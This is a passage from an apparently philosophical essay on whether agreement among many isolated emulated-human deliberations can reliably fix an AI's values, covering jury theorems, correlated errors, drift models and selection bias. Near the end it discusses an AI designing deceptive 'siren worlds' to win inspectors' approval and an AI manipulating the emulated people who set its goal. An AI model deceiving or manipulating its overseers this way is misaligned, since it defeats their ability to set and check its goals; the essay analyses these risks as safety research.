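Agreement on a strange answer can therefore be better evidence than agreement on an ordinary one. Bovens and Hartmann (2003) discuss this in *Testimony* as "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which several independent witnesses may inspire more confidence with an initially less plausible report than with a more plausible one. If three isolated groups all conclude that insects count only when they are in swarms, chance is an unlikely explanation. But the strange answer also starts with lower odds, so it will not always end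 up more probable than an ordinary one.

Each run that gives a different answer also multiplies the odds, by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), or about 0.44. If three runs out of five give answer A, the combined factor is about 43. If three out of ten do, the factor is 0.74, which is slight evidence against A. An organiser who reported only the three agreeing runs could still claim a factor of 216, so she should fix the number of runs in advance and report all of them.

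Nobody has measured *p* or *q* for emulated deliberation, and small changes in them matter a lot. If *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.3, three agreeing runs multiply the odds by 8. If *q* is also 0.6, the odds stay the same no matter how many runs agree. *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (Poston, 2021) discusses proofs by several philosophers that, under certain probabilistic conditions, agreement among reports cannot make a claim more probable. The case where *p* equals *q* is a simple example.

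### Condorcet's jury theorem

When the runs disagree, the organisers might go with the majority. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about majority votes between two options, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its two conditions: each voter has the same probability of being correct, which is more than one half, and whether one voter is correct is independent of whether the others are. If both hold, the probability that the majority is correct rises with the number of voters (an odd number, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

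For example, if each run is right 60% of the time, the majority of three runs is right 65% of the time. With 11 runs this rises to 75%, and with 101 runs to 98%. Similarly, a coin that lands heads 60% of the time might easily come up tails in two of three tosses, but is very unlikely to do so in most of a hundred. The theorem also implies that if each run is wrong more often than right, adding runs makes the majority less reliable. If each run is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 runs is right about 2% of the time.

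Similar results hold for other kinds of answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version by List and Goodin for more than two options, in which voters only need to be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. So if 30% of runs find the right answer and the rest scatter over ten wrong ones, the most common answer will probably be right. If each run gives a number, such as how much weight to give an insect's suffering, the average of many independent runs approaches the true value if the runs are not biased in one direction.

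In this comparison, each run counts as one voter, however many people it contains. Twelve people who have talked for a thousand years share nearly all their arguments, so their unanimity is little better evidence than the opinion of one well-informed member. Discussion still helps, because people usually judge better when they pool what they know, although they may also follow a bad leader or copy one another's mistakes. Letting people talk within runs but not between them is a sensible way to get some of the benefits of both discussion and independence.

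### Why isolated runs may not be independent

The same thing can influence several runs even if they have no contact with each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, give the example of jurors who see more good in a defendant on sunny days. Even if the jurors never speak, one juror's mistaken vote to acquit is evidence that the weather is good, and therefore that another juror is more likely to make the same mistake.

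Emulated runs would have many such common causes. They share human psychology, so if people find it hard to sympathise with animals that have no facial expressions, every run has that difficulty. They also share an emulator, the software that runs the modelled brains, which might dampen disgust slightly in everyone. They share a question too, and if the organisers ask how much insects count "compared with" humans, all the groups may assume that a single scale exists. Changing who speaks first would not remove any of these common causes.

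Dietrich and Spiekermann analyze how common causes affect the jury theorem. They divide problems into easy ones, on which each person is right with some probability above one half, and hard ones, on which the evidence or circumstances mislead people and each person is wrong with that same probability. Suppose the same is true of runs, the probability is 80%, and 70% of problems are easy. A single run is then right 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). With a huge number of runs, the majority is right on almost every easy problem and wrong on almost every hard one, so it is right about 70% of the time, only eight percentage points more than a single run.

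The votes also wouldn't show whether the runs had faced an easy problem, where about 80% choose the right answer, or a hard one, where about 80% choose the wrong answer. The organisers would see an 80–20 split either way. With more runs, they could measure the split more precisely, but they still wouldn't know which side was right.

If most problems are hard, meaning that a run is more likely to be wrong than right, adding runs makes the majority less accurate. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that this situation shouldn't last when there are only two answers, because someone who noticed that she was usually wrong could reverse her opinions. Their argument is good for weather forecasts, which can be checked the next day, but much weaker for questions about values, such as whether insects matter morally, because nobody later learns the right answer.

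Extra runs would help more if each brought new information. When chemists test a liquid for some substance, each experiment provides another measurement, although something like the liquid's acidity might still spoil them all. Groups running on a computer and deliberating about insects mostly reinterpret the same library, so after the first few dozen runs, the organisers may get many more interpretations but hardly any new evidence.

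### The effective number of runs

One way to see the cost of common causes is to ask how many independent runs would be as informative as the ones the organisers have. Suppose each run estimates a number, and the variance of its error is σ². The variance measures how widely the errors spread. If the errors are independent, the variance of the average of *n* estimates is σ²/*n*. If the average correlation between pairs of errors is *r*, the variance of the average is

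σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

The extra term comes from the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of runs, whose errors no longer cancel out completely. To find how many independent runs would do equally well, set this equal to σ²/*m* and solve for *m*:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For 1,000 runs with an average correlation of 0.2, the denominator is 200.8 and *m* is 4.98, so the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about five independent ones.

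| Average correlation | 10 runs count as | 100 runs count as | 1,000 runs count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

However many runs there are, the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*. We can see why by splitting each run's error into a part that all runs share and a part of its own. A correlation of 0.2 then means a fifth of the variance comes from the shared part. Averaging many runs removes nearly all of their separate errors but none of the shared error.

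Ten runs with a correlation of 0.1 provide slightly more evidence than a thousand runs with a correlation of 0.2. The organisers should therefore usually prefer a few groups that would make different mistakes to many more copies of the same twelve people. This supports Dai's preference for diverse civilizations, provided the differences don't make the groups much less competent.

The correlation between runs' errors is hard to estimate because the organisers don't know the true answer. If 95 of 100 runs agree, they may have found the truth or made the same mistake. The organisers could include questions with known answers, such as logic puzzles, and count how often runs get the same ones wrong. But runs that make different mistakes in logic may still make the same mistakes about animals. Later sections report measurements of such correlations between separate programming teams and between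 AI models.

The effective number measures only how precise an average is, so the organisers can't substitute 4.98 for *n* in (*p*/*q*)ⁿ. The probability that a thousand runs all make the same mistake depends on more than the correlation between pairs. In particular, the possibility that a manipulator reached every run requires a separate calculation.

### When agreement makes the source more credible

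So far the organisers have treated the reliability of the runs as known. In practice they would be unsure whether the emulator works, and the answers could also change how reliable they think it is. Bovens and Hartmann (2002) study the equivalent problem for scientific instruments in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. In their model, an instrument is either fully reliable or a randomizer, which gives a positive report with a fixed probability whatever the truth is. They ask whether a scientist should prefer two positive reports from one instrument or one positive report from each of two independent instruments.

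Two instruments are not always better than one. In one of their examples, a hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%. The instruments test a consequence that holds 90% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a positive report 20% of the time. Two positive reports from separate instruments raise the probability of the hypothesis to 77%, while two from the same instrument raise it to 80%.

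The single instrument does better because a randomizer would give two positive reports in a row only 4% of the time. Two positive reports from one instrument therefore raise the probability that it is reliable from 20% to about 76%. With separate instruments, the probability rises only to about 46% for each, because each has given just one report. In this model, the single instrument loses its advantage when the instruments are fairly trustworthy to begin with, or when a randomizer would often give positive reports.

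If several runs of an emulated deliberation on one emulator agree, that might be some evidence that the emulator works. If a fault scrambled people's thoughts at random, we would expect a hundred groups to give very different answers, many of them nonsense, so a clear consensus makes that sort of fault unlikely.

But an emulator could also fail by pushing everyone the same way. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, find it strange to assume that an unreliable shared source has no consistent direction to its errors. They replace the randomizer with a source that, if unreliable, is always biased toward a positive report or always toward a negative one. When one such source reports twice on the same point, the second report adds nothing, because it was bound to match the first. With Bovens and Hartmann's numbers, the probability of the hypothesis would rise to 65% after the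 first report and stay there. Two fully independent sources would still raise it to 77%.

Asking the shared source about something else can reduce confidence in the original hypothesis. In one of Claveau and Grenier's examples, a positive report raises the probability of a hypothesis from 50% to 79%. A second positive report, about a different consequence that often fails to hold even when the hypothesis is true, lowers it to 67%. The two reports also raise the probability that the source is biased toward positive reports, from 8% to 39% and then to 67%. An emulator that made everyone slightly too agreeable might arouse suspicion in the same way. If every run answered yes about insects, plants, rocks and a theory the organisers favoured, the organisers should probably trust the answer about insects less than if they had asked only about insects.

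Some questions are also about something that would make the runs unreliable. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, give the example of asking people whether humans suffer from confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. If they do, the people answering are less reliable. Similarly, suppose a hundred human groups have to decide whether humans are unfairly biased toward their own species. Groups without the bias might deny having it 90% of the time, and groups with it 80%. One denial then multiplies the odds that there is no bias by only 1.125, and three independent denials by about 1.4. But the denials are unlikely to be independent, so even a hundred of them might be weak evidence.

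### What a correct answer about values would be

The jury theorem applies only if the question has a correct answer that does not depend on which groups deliberate or how they reach their conclusion. We can safely assume such an answer exists for how many neurons an ant has, but many people doubt that one exists for how much the ant's suffering matters.

A moral realist, someone who believes in moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, can use the calculations with little change. Many realists think that basic moral truths could not have been otherwise, but they can still sensibly ask what conclusions the runs would reach if A were wrong. Mathematical truths couldn't have been otherwise either, and we can be unsure whether a mathematician would spot the error in a false conjecture. For a realist, agreement between runs is at best evidence, since even a thousand agreeing runs could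 all be wrong. A realist should still become more confident when isolated runs agree, if they expect human deliberation to reach moral truths more often than it reaches any particular mistake.

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street gives a reason to doubt that human deliberation tends to find such truths. She argues that evolution has greatly influenced what people value, and challenges realists to explain how this influence relates to the independent truths they believe in. If the two are unrelated, our values could be right only by a remarkable coincidence. If evolution favoured ancestors who recognised moral truths, realists need to explain why recognising them would have helped anyone have more children, since loving one's children, for example, helps with that whether or not it is good.

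Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate this kind of argument with a person who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief might still be true, but the person no longer has a good reason to hold it. If a hundred people in separate rooms have taken the same pill, their agreement is no better evidence than one person's opinion. In terms of the earlier calculation, the sceptic claims that *p* equals *q*, meaning that evolved minds would converge on A equally often whether or not A was true.

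Realists have several replies. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the main objections to the idea that our moral attitudes track moral facts are flawed. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can answer Street whether a particular normative claim is true or false, so her dilemma adds nothing to the worries they already had. Others object that similar reasoning would undermine many beliefs outside morality. A third factor might also explain both a belief and its truth. For instance, if survival is usually good, evolution would have led us to a true belief by favouring creatures that valued survival. A sceptic will answer that this defends value judgments by assuming one.

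I find it most useful to reply only that evolution explains some conclusions much better than others. If every run concludes that one's own children matter more than strangers, evolution predicts this so well that the agreement is little evidence that the conclusion is true. If every run concludes that a stranger's suffering matters just as much as one's own child's, evolution is a less obvious explanation. Some philosophers whom Dale and Saad discuss use evolution to cast doubt on egoism, but not on impartial concern for everyone's good. The runs might still share some other cause, such as a library full of work by impartial philosophers. Dai's diverse civilizations would help, because they would not all share our evolutionary history.

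Street argues that the dilemma doesn't affect antirealist views, on which there are no such independent truths about value. She favours a form of constructivism, which Dale and Saad describe as the view that moral facts are those a certain procedure would construct from people's actual moral attitudes. On a closely related view that Carlsmith examines, a person's true values are whatever good reflection would lead her to. If reflection from many starting points reliably leads to the same values, those are her true values; if it doesn't, the phrase "true values" may not refer to anything definite. On this view, convergence between runs is part of what makes an answer correct, rather than evidence of a truth independent of the runs.

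If the correct values are supposed to be those that human reflection reaches, Dietrich and Spiekermann's jury theorems do not apply directly, because they exclude cases where people's opinions determine what is correct. The runs are then more like people in an opinion poll, a sample from which the organisers estimate what share of all possible good runs would give answer A. If they choose the seeds at random and all 100 runs give answer A, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the possible runs would give another answer. With 12 agreeing runs, that upper limit is about 22%. Human psychology no longer reduces the effective number of runs, since it is part of the reflection being sampled. A fault in the emulator still matters, because the organisers would then be sampling from the wrong kind of reflection.

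If one archivist has captured all hundred runs, they will agree, but nobody would want to define her conclusion as correct. Someone who holds this view therefore needs more than a count of agreeing runs to tell good reflection from bad. Good reflection might also include learning about evolution. Dale and Saad imagine a person who believes that wasting food is always wrong but would give up that belief after reflecting with full information, because of certain facts about evolution. A hundred runs without those facts might all keep the belief, and by that person's own standard they would all be wrong.

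## Models of drift: what disagreement between runs can show

A hundred runs might also disagree about wasting food or about insects, and the organisers would want to know whether something had gone wrong. A simple model of drift can help by predicting how far apart the runs should be after a given time if they change only by chance.

### Random steps with and without a pull

One model places each run's view on a single scale, such as how much an insect's suffering counts, and starts every run at the same point. In each period, say ten years, accidents move a run's view by a random step that is as likely to go up as down. Somebody might lose a document, or a persuasive member might fall out with the others. If the steps are independent and each has variance *s*², their variances add up, so the variance between runs after *t* periods is *s*²*t*. The typical distance from the start is the square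 root of this, so it takes four times as long to double.

Now suppose there is also a resting point. People who drift towards ignoring insects might sooner or later watch an injured ant and reconsider, while people who drift towards treating ants like children might notice what this would cost. In each period, a run closes a fraction *k* of the gap between its view and the resting point, and then takes its random step. Closing the gap multiplies the existing variance *V* by (1 − *k*)², and the step adds *s*², so the new variance is

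(1 − *k*)²*V* + *s*².

The variance stops growing when this equals *V*, at *V* = *s*²/(1 − (1 − *k*)²). With *s* = 1 and *k* = 0.1, it levels off at 1/0.19, or about 5.3.

| Periods | Variance with drift alone | Variance with a pull |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.3 |

After two periods the two cases look almost the same, but after a hundred the variance is 19 times as large with drift alone.

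### Comparing runs at several lengths

The variance needs to be measured more than once, because nobody knows *s* for emulated people. A variance of 5.3 after 100 periods could come from steps of size 1 with a pull, or from steps of about 0.23 with no pull. Measuring at ten periods as well would distinguish the two, because the variance then would be about 4.6 with the pull and 0.5 without it. Between ten periods and a hundred, the variance grows tenfold under drift alone, whatever the size of the steps, but by only 14% with this pull.

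The two lengths need to be far apart, because a few runs give only a rough estimate of the variance. If the views follow a bell curve, the estimate from twelve runs is typically off by about 40%. An error that large could easily hide the difference between 4.6 and 5.3, but not between 10 and 100.

The organisers could take both measurements from the same runs. But if they asked each group for its opinion in year 100, the group might feel committed to its answer and spend the next 900 years defending it. The organisers could instead copy the group and question the copy, although this creates more people whose welfare matters.

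Some runs could also start far apart on purpose. With drift alone, two runs that start 20 units apart will still be 20 apart on average, however long they run. A pull that closes a tenth of the average gap each period shrinks it to 7 after ten periods and 0.1 after fifty. This is a useful check on groups that all begin with the same opinion, which might still agree after a century only because they have hardly moved.

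A plateau in the spread can have other causes. If the scale runs from 0 to 100, runs that wander at random will eventually spread evenly over it, and their variance will stop growing at about 833. Groups might also become rigid, which the organisers can detect by following individual runs. With a pull of one tenth, a run's position in one period is only weakly related to its position ten periods later (a correlation of about 0.35). If every run stays exactly where it was, the groups have probably stopped thinking about the question.

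### Patterns and their possible causes

If deliberations had several resting points, runs would form clusters. The Santa Fe Institute defines a basin of attraction as the set of starting points from which a system reaches the same final state. A swinging pendulum has one basin, because it always stops at the lowest point. Systems with tens or hundreds of dimensions can have basins with fractal boundaries, which remain intricate however closely one looks. If deliberations had such boundaries, changing one speaker's turn might move a run from one cluster to another. The organisers would struggle to predict which cluster the next run would reach, but they could still estimate the share of runs that reaches each one.

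Parallel runs might also miss a rare cluster of answers, since even a hundred agreeing runs cannot rule out an answer that 2% of runs would reach.

| Pattern | Possible causes | What the pattern leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The spread keeps growing | Drift; honest work on a question that keeps raising new issues; a pull too weak to show yet | Whether accidents or new reasons move the runs |
| The spread levels off | A pull toward one resting point; the ends of the scale; groups that have stopped changing their minds | Whether the runs have settled on a good answer or on a common prejudice |
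| The runs form clusters | Several resting points; a few distinct kinds of seed; capture of some runs by one faction or idea | Whether all the clusters are acceptable |
| One run is far from the rest | Capture; a software fault; a rare mistake; a rare discovery | Whether that run or the majority is right |
| All the runs move the same way | Good arguments that every group finds; a bias in the setting; one manipulator who reaches every run | Whether to welcome the change, since all these causes can leave the spread unchanged |

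The last row follows from the model. If something pushes every run upward by 0.2 per period, a pull of 0.1 will hold them around a point 2 units higher than before (0.2 divided by 0.1). The variance will still be 5.3, so an organiser who looks only at the spread will not notice the push. She has to compare the average conclusion with the starting point, and even that will show only that the groups changed their minds.

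### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from one ancestral strain and kept them in separate flasks under the same conditions. Each day, his group moved a hundredth of every population to fresh liquid containing a little sugar, and they regularly froze samples that could be revived later. Half the populations carried a harmless genetic marker that gave their colonies a different colour on a test plate, so the researchers could tell if bacteria had crossed from one half to the other.

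The twelve populations were isolated from one another but adapted to the same environment in many similar ways. The cells became larger in all twelve flasks, and after 20,000 generations the populations typically grew about 70% faster than their ancestor.

All twelve also lost the ability to feed on ribose, a sugar that was not in the liquid. Losing it gave them a slight advantage, but the change was so consistent partly because the ancestor had a mobile piece of DNA beside the genes for using ribose, which made those genes unusually easy to lose. Somebody who saw only the twelve matching results might attribute the loss entirely to the environment and miss the role of the shared ancestor. Similarly, if twelve copies of the same group all stop caring about insects, they may have found a good reason, or the original group may have held the concern so weakly that almost anything could have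 ended it.

After about 31,500 generations, one population had evolved the ability to grow on citrate, and its numbers rose several-fold. The liquid had always contained citrate, but *E. coli* normally cannot use it as food when oxygen is present. The researchers first suspected contamination by another species, but genetic tests showed that the bacteria descended from the original strain. None of the other eleven populations had made the change when Lenski's group reported it in 2008.

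A rule that kept only the majority result would have discarded the one flask whose bacteria evolved to use citrate. An observer who stopped after 10,000 generations would have seen no citrate use in any of the twelve populations, and might have concluded that *E. coli* could never evolve it. So a run that differs sharply from the others should be examined before anyone dismisses it as corrupt, and runs that have long agreed may still diverge later.

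To investigate how the departure came about, Lenski's group revived frozen samples from different points in that population's history and let them evolve again. Citrate use reappeared in a few of these replays, all started from about generation 20,000 or later. Earlier mutations had apparently made the final step much more likely. If organisers saved copies of a deliberation every ten years, they could likewise restart an odd run from year 100, year 200 and so on to find out when its conclusion became likely.

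The comparison is weaker for judging the result. Lenski could put evolved bacteria and their ancestor in the same flask and see which grew faster. Making two moral views compete can't settle whether insects matter, because a view can spread easily and still be wrong.

### Why order might matter

Yudkowsky had some hope that people's values would overlap after enough thought. In *The Meaning of Right*, a 2008 essay, he points out that if three people find a pie, the idea of giving each of them a third will occur to all three. He thinks such shared intuitions, and the similarity of human minds, give us reason to think present disagreements may be resolvable. Two people who knew all the facts and had a million years to think might agree much more than they do in a heated argument, though he adds that they might not.

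One less hopeful reader of the essay imagined two resting points for human morality. At one, people want to raise everyone's quality of life, and at the other they want their own group to be as far ahead of everyone else as possible. The reader saw no mathematical reason why reflection should favour the first. Somebody replied that the second was better understood as wanting one's own group to do well, and that anyone who knew the life story of every person on Earth would come to include them all in the group. If this is right, two clusters of runs might merge once the runs have more information. It would be worth testing this by giving some runs a much larger library.

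A commenter named Marcello made a more general objection under Yudkowsky's essays on ethics in 2008. He saw no reason to expect extrapolated values to be coherent, because extrapolation might be chaotic. As with Carlsmith's books read in a different order, the arguments you heard first, and your mood at the time, could affect which later ones you trusted. For example, a group that first hears about bees avoiding painful heat may treat behaviour as the best evidence of suffering and later find arguments about neuron counts irrelevant. A group that starts with neuron counts might treat those as the best evidence and later find the bees' behaviour irrelevant.

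In a chaotic system, unlike in the random-step model above, tiny differences grow by multiplication. If the difference between two runs doubled every year, a difference of one part in a million would be as large as the whole scale after about twenty years. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) explains that chaos theory can show that some things cannot be reliably predicted, however intelligent the predictor, and that these seem to include some things about human brains. An AI that tried to estimate the spread without running any deliberations, as in Yudkowsky's plan, might therefore be able to predict only the rough distribution of outcomes.

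But an unpredictable conversation can still have a predictable conclusion. A marble dropped into a large bowl bounces unpredictably, but it will end up at the bottom. Marcello's objection depends on the stronger claim that accidents affect which conclusions people reach, as well as how they reach them.

### Ten people who reason alone

*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) uses a computer model to test something close to this stronger claim. In reflective equilibrium, a standard method in ethics, you compare your principles with your intuitions about particular cases and adjust one or the other until they fit. The model simulates ten people who each do this properly, without talking to one another, to see whether they reach the same principle.

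In the model, a case is a list of five yes-or-no features, so there are 32 possible cases. A principle consists of a typical case and a tolerance, the number of features in which another case can differ from the typical one and still fall under the principle. The 32 typical cases and four useful levels of tolerance give 128 possible end points. Two people who picked end points at random would match less than 1% of the time.

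Each simulated person goes through the cases one by one. Some cases come with an intuition that the person should accept or reject them. When the intuition conflicts with the principle, the person can change the typical case, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition, or leave the case for later. Most people in the model choose a favourite option at least 90% of the time. They never reverse an earlier verdict, and the rules guarantee that everyone eventually reaches an equilibrium.

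The choice between these options can change later judgments. Suppose the features are whether an animal has an expressive face, feels pain, lives in groups, learns, and is large. Two people start with the principle that an animal counts morally if it has at least four of the five. Both feel that a bee should count, though they believe it only feels pain, lives in groups, and learns. One of them decides that the typical animal that counts is small, and the other that it has no expressive face. Either change gives the bee a fourth matching feature, so it now counts. But when they consider a small, sociable animal with an expressive face that feels pain but cannot learn, the first person includes it and the second does not, even though both have applied the method correctly.

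Baumgaertner and Lassiter found that unless the ten people shared a great deal, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. A shared starting principle helped most. Averaged over the other settings, every result with a shared principle was better than every result with different ones. But people with the same starting principle still diverged, and they diverged more if they had more intuitions, because each conflict was another chance to make a different choice.

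The ten people agreed much more when they shared a starting principle, a usual way of handling conflicts, a ranking of which features mattered most, the number of intuitions, and the order of the cases, but even then they did not always agree. Giving the intuitions a common theme, so that people only felt like accepting cases with one key feature, helped when intuitions were rare but made no noticeable difference when a tenth or more of the cases came with an intuition. Most of the disagreements were substantial, since the final principles often differed in several features.

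These results support Marcello and also suggest that convergence is not always a good sign. In the model, people with no intuitions who start with the same principle always agree, because nothing makes them question it. A hundred runs could likewise agree because the groups had few convictions of their own and applied the rule in the organisers' instructions.

The model probably exaggerates the effect of accidents. Baumgaertner and Lassiter do not let people reverse earlier verdicts, so that each person can reach an equilibrium more easily, but this also makes every early accident permanent. Real people can go back to the bee after a hundred years and decide they were wrong about it, which might bring some of them together again. The simulated people also consider one case at a time, and the paper leaves open whether they would agree more often if they could see all the cases from the beginning.

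The ten simulated people never speak to each other, so each is more like a whole run than a member of a group. The paper suggests that real communities reach agreement largely through interaction, though the model does not test this. If that is right, members of one run should agree with each other fairly easily, and separate runs should agree much less.

### Whether divergence would be a failure

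Yudkowsky answered Marcello that an AI should act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, which is much like his 2004 rule against guessing. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* includes this condition in its definition of the proposal, under which the AI does what people would want only to the extent that most of them would predictably want the same things. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, even if they disagreed about much else.

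Runs with different conclusions can still agree about many decisions. Suppose twelve runs estimate that an insect's suffering matters between a ten-thousandth and a hundredth as much as a person's. A change in farming would spare a million insects some amount of pain, but would cause the same amount of pain to each of ten people. Even on the lowest estimate, the benefit equals sparing a hundred people, so all twelve runs approve the change. If the change would hurt a thousand people instead, the run with the lowest estimate would reject it, while the run with the highest would still accept it. On Yudkowsky's rule, the AI could make the first change but should not make the second.

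Critics have replied that this assumes substantial agreement, which is what Marcello doubted. If every run endorses only that people shouldn't be turned into paperclips, the AI will have very little to do. A defender can answer that people already make plans and decide which of their desires to act on, so reflection should produce at least as much coherence as they have now. That is a reasonable expectation for one person, but it doesn't show that different people, or different runs, would agree.

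Another commenter, orthonormal, accepted that the process would be chaotic but questioned whether this mattered so much. In orthonormal's example, a thousand copies of Paul Christiano live together comfortably and immortally while they discuss what an AI should do with the universe. The AI acts once a large supermajority supports a plan it can carry out. Slightly different versions of this arrangement might lead to quite different futures. But orthonormal would consider it a pretty good outcome if an honest random draw from all those versions decided the future, and the existence of many possible answers doesn't make filling the universe with paperclips just as good.

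This seems right, and it means that the spread is a poor measure of quality. Suppose the original people could score every outcome out of 100. If a hundred runs give thirty different answers that all score between 80 and 90, picking one at random is fairly safe, but if all the runs agree on an answer that scores 30, the outcome is bad despite their agreement. Nobody can see these scores, so orthonormal's argument depends on having other reasons to believe that the deliberations are good.

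Choosing the most common answer is a bad rule when honest runs disagree widely, even if most of the runs are honest. Suppose a faction has captured ten of a hundred runs and makes them all give its preferred answer, while the other ninety scatter over thirty answers, or about three runs each. The most common answer will almost certainly be the faction's, whereas a run drawn at random would give that answer only 10% of the time. Requiring at least half the runs to agree would avoid this problem, but in this example no answer would qualify.

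### Four readings of divergence

Disagreement between runs can mean that the groups drifted, that they honestly followed different seeds, that the question has several acceptable answers, or that someone captured some of the runs. The organisers can do better than guess which of these explanations apply, though more than one can be true at once.

To look for drift, organizers could prepare ten different starting conditions and launch ten runs from each, changing only the random number that decides who speaks first. If runs with the same starting conditions end up as far apart as runs with different ones, chance is producing most of the disagreement. If runs with the same starting conditions end up close together while the others differ, the starting conditions are responsible. Whether their effect looks like drift depends on which condition changed. A group in which a farmer has replaced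 a biologist may care about different things, and can honestly reach a different conclusion. The order of topics is not a reason to value insects less, so a large effect of order looks more like drift, even if the participants were sincere throughout.

The organisers could test whether several answers are acceptable by recording every group's conclusion and then letting copies of the groups read each other's reasons. Two groups might keep their own answers but agree that the other's is reasonable. If one group changes its mind and the other doesn't, the first may have missed something, or it may have read an argument like Carlsmith's novel, which converts its readers whether or not it should. If all the groups agree after reading the same documents, the organisers should count this as the result of one joint discussion rather than as a hundred separate confirmations.

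Replays are the best way to look for capture. The organisers could restore the suspicious run from a copy saved before the archivist took over the files, give her job to someone else, and repeat the deliberation twenty times. If the unusual conclusion almost never returns without her, but usually returns when she keeps the job, she is probably the cause. Replays would look the same if she were the only person who had noticed a flaw, so somebody also has to check whether she persuaded the others with arguments or kept documents from them.

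## How one influence on every run defeats the comparison

Replays can expose the archivist only if her run stands out from the others. If she influences all hundred runs, nobody has a reason to restart any of them. The organisers see the agreement they hoped for, with a hundred groups reaching the same conclusion without exchanging a message.

An influence on every run can come from the equipment, the question, the people who handle the results, or the subject itself.

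### The emulator and the question

All the runs may depend on the same software. Suppose an update makes people slightly less prone to doubt, so that they stop looking for objections a little sooner. Nobody inside a run would notice, because everyone they know would be affected too. Conclusions that come easily to people would win more often in every run, and the organisers would see agreement between runs improve after the update.

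Somebody could also interfere on purpose. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) considers an agent that simulates a person and has far more resources than that person. If the agent can alter the person's surroundings, it can control what the person says without the person realising. Whoever operates the emulator has this power over every run at once.

Someone can influence every run through the wording of the question, without technical access. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) mentions the trolley problem, in which you can save several people from a runaway train by sacrificing one person. In one version you pull a lever to divert the train, and in the other you push someone in front of it. The versions are formally quite similar, but people tend to react to them differently. If a hundred groups all began with the lever version, they might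 agree that the sacrifice is right, while a hundred that all began with the push version might agree that it is wrong. Either result would look robust to someone who saw only that set of runs.

In a thousand years, the groups would probably think of the other version themselves. They are less likely to correct a request for a single number, and a group that rejects the idea of a single scale may just enter zero.

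### Whoever chooses which runs to read

Nobody can read a million deliberations that each lasted a thousand years, so a person or a program has to choose some. Suppose 1% of the runs, or 10,000, conclude that only humans matter. A selector that favors this conclusion can give the reader a hundred complete, genuine records that all support it, even though every group deliberated honestly and alone.

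A selector with no favourite answer can also cause trouble by looking for the most impressive runs. Armstrong's essay *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* explains why by imagining an evil AI that can only design possible future worlds for people to inspect. If they approve of one, it becomes real. The AI designs a "siren world", which seems irresistibly attractive but hides terrible suffering where the inspectors won't find it. Their tests must be much simpler than a whole universe, so Armstrong expects a superintelligent AI to succeed.

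Armstrong then removes the AI from the scenario. Siren worlds are possible whether or not anyone designs them, so an unlimited search for the world that inspectors like best would still find them. It would also find what he calls marketing worlds, which hide no deliberate evil but are perfectly suited to impressing the inspectors and may be terrible in every other respect. He compares a superintelligence that leaves happy people largely free with one that controls puppets that can appear to feel anything. If both superintelligences know the scale an observer will use to rank their worlds, the puppet world will probably score higher.

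Suppose someone picks the ten best deliberations out of a million, scoring each run by how carefully the participants seem to consider objections. The highest scores may go to groups in which somebody raises each objection as a ritual, everyone praises it, and nobody changes their mind. If such groups also tend to favour the same conclusion, her ten runs will agree, and she will think they have confirmed one another.

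### An argument that every run finds

Carlsmith's novel turned its readers into egoists. An argument could do the same to a whole run, and isolating the groups would not contain it if every group could think of the argument independently.

This becomes more likely over time. Suppose each of ten groups has a 20% chance of finding the argument in any given century and always accepts it. The chance that all ten have found it is about 32% after a thousand years, 89% after two thousand and 99% after three thousand. The groups might disagree for centuries and then come to agree one by one, without anyone manipulating them.

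Good arguments spread in the same way. Any group that finds a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers will accept it, and we would not call that capture. The organisers need to know whether the groups would have resisted the argument if it were bad. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019) describes someone who refuses to change his mind about the early Bronze Age, however good the case sounds, because he knows he can't tell sound theories of ancient history from crackpot ones. If false arguments convince him just as often as true ones, he learns nothing from being convinced. The organisers would likewise learn nothing from the agreement of a hundred groups with the same weakness.

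Dale and Saad suggest that philosophical arguments for revising our values might drastically change the values of AIs. Emulated people might be vulnerable to them too. Replays wouldn't help much, because a group restarted from year 100 would probably find the same argument. If each group's opinion changed soon after it found the argument, the replays would at least show the organisers which argument to examine. But the people who examine it also have human minds, so it may persuade them for the same reasons.

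### An AI whose goal depends on the answer

In Christiano's scheme, the AI need not contact the emulated people who set its goal. In the discussion *formalizing value extrapolation*, Wei Dai worried that the AI might still use "acausal control" to make them define a goal that was easy to achieve.

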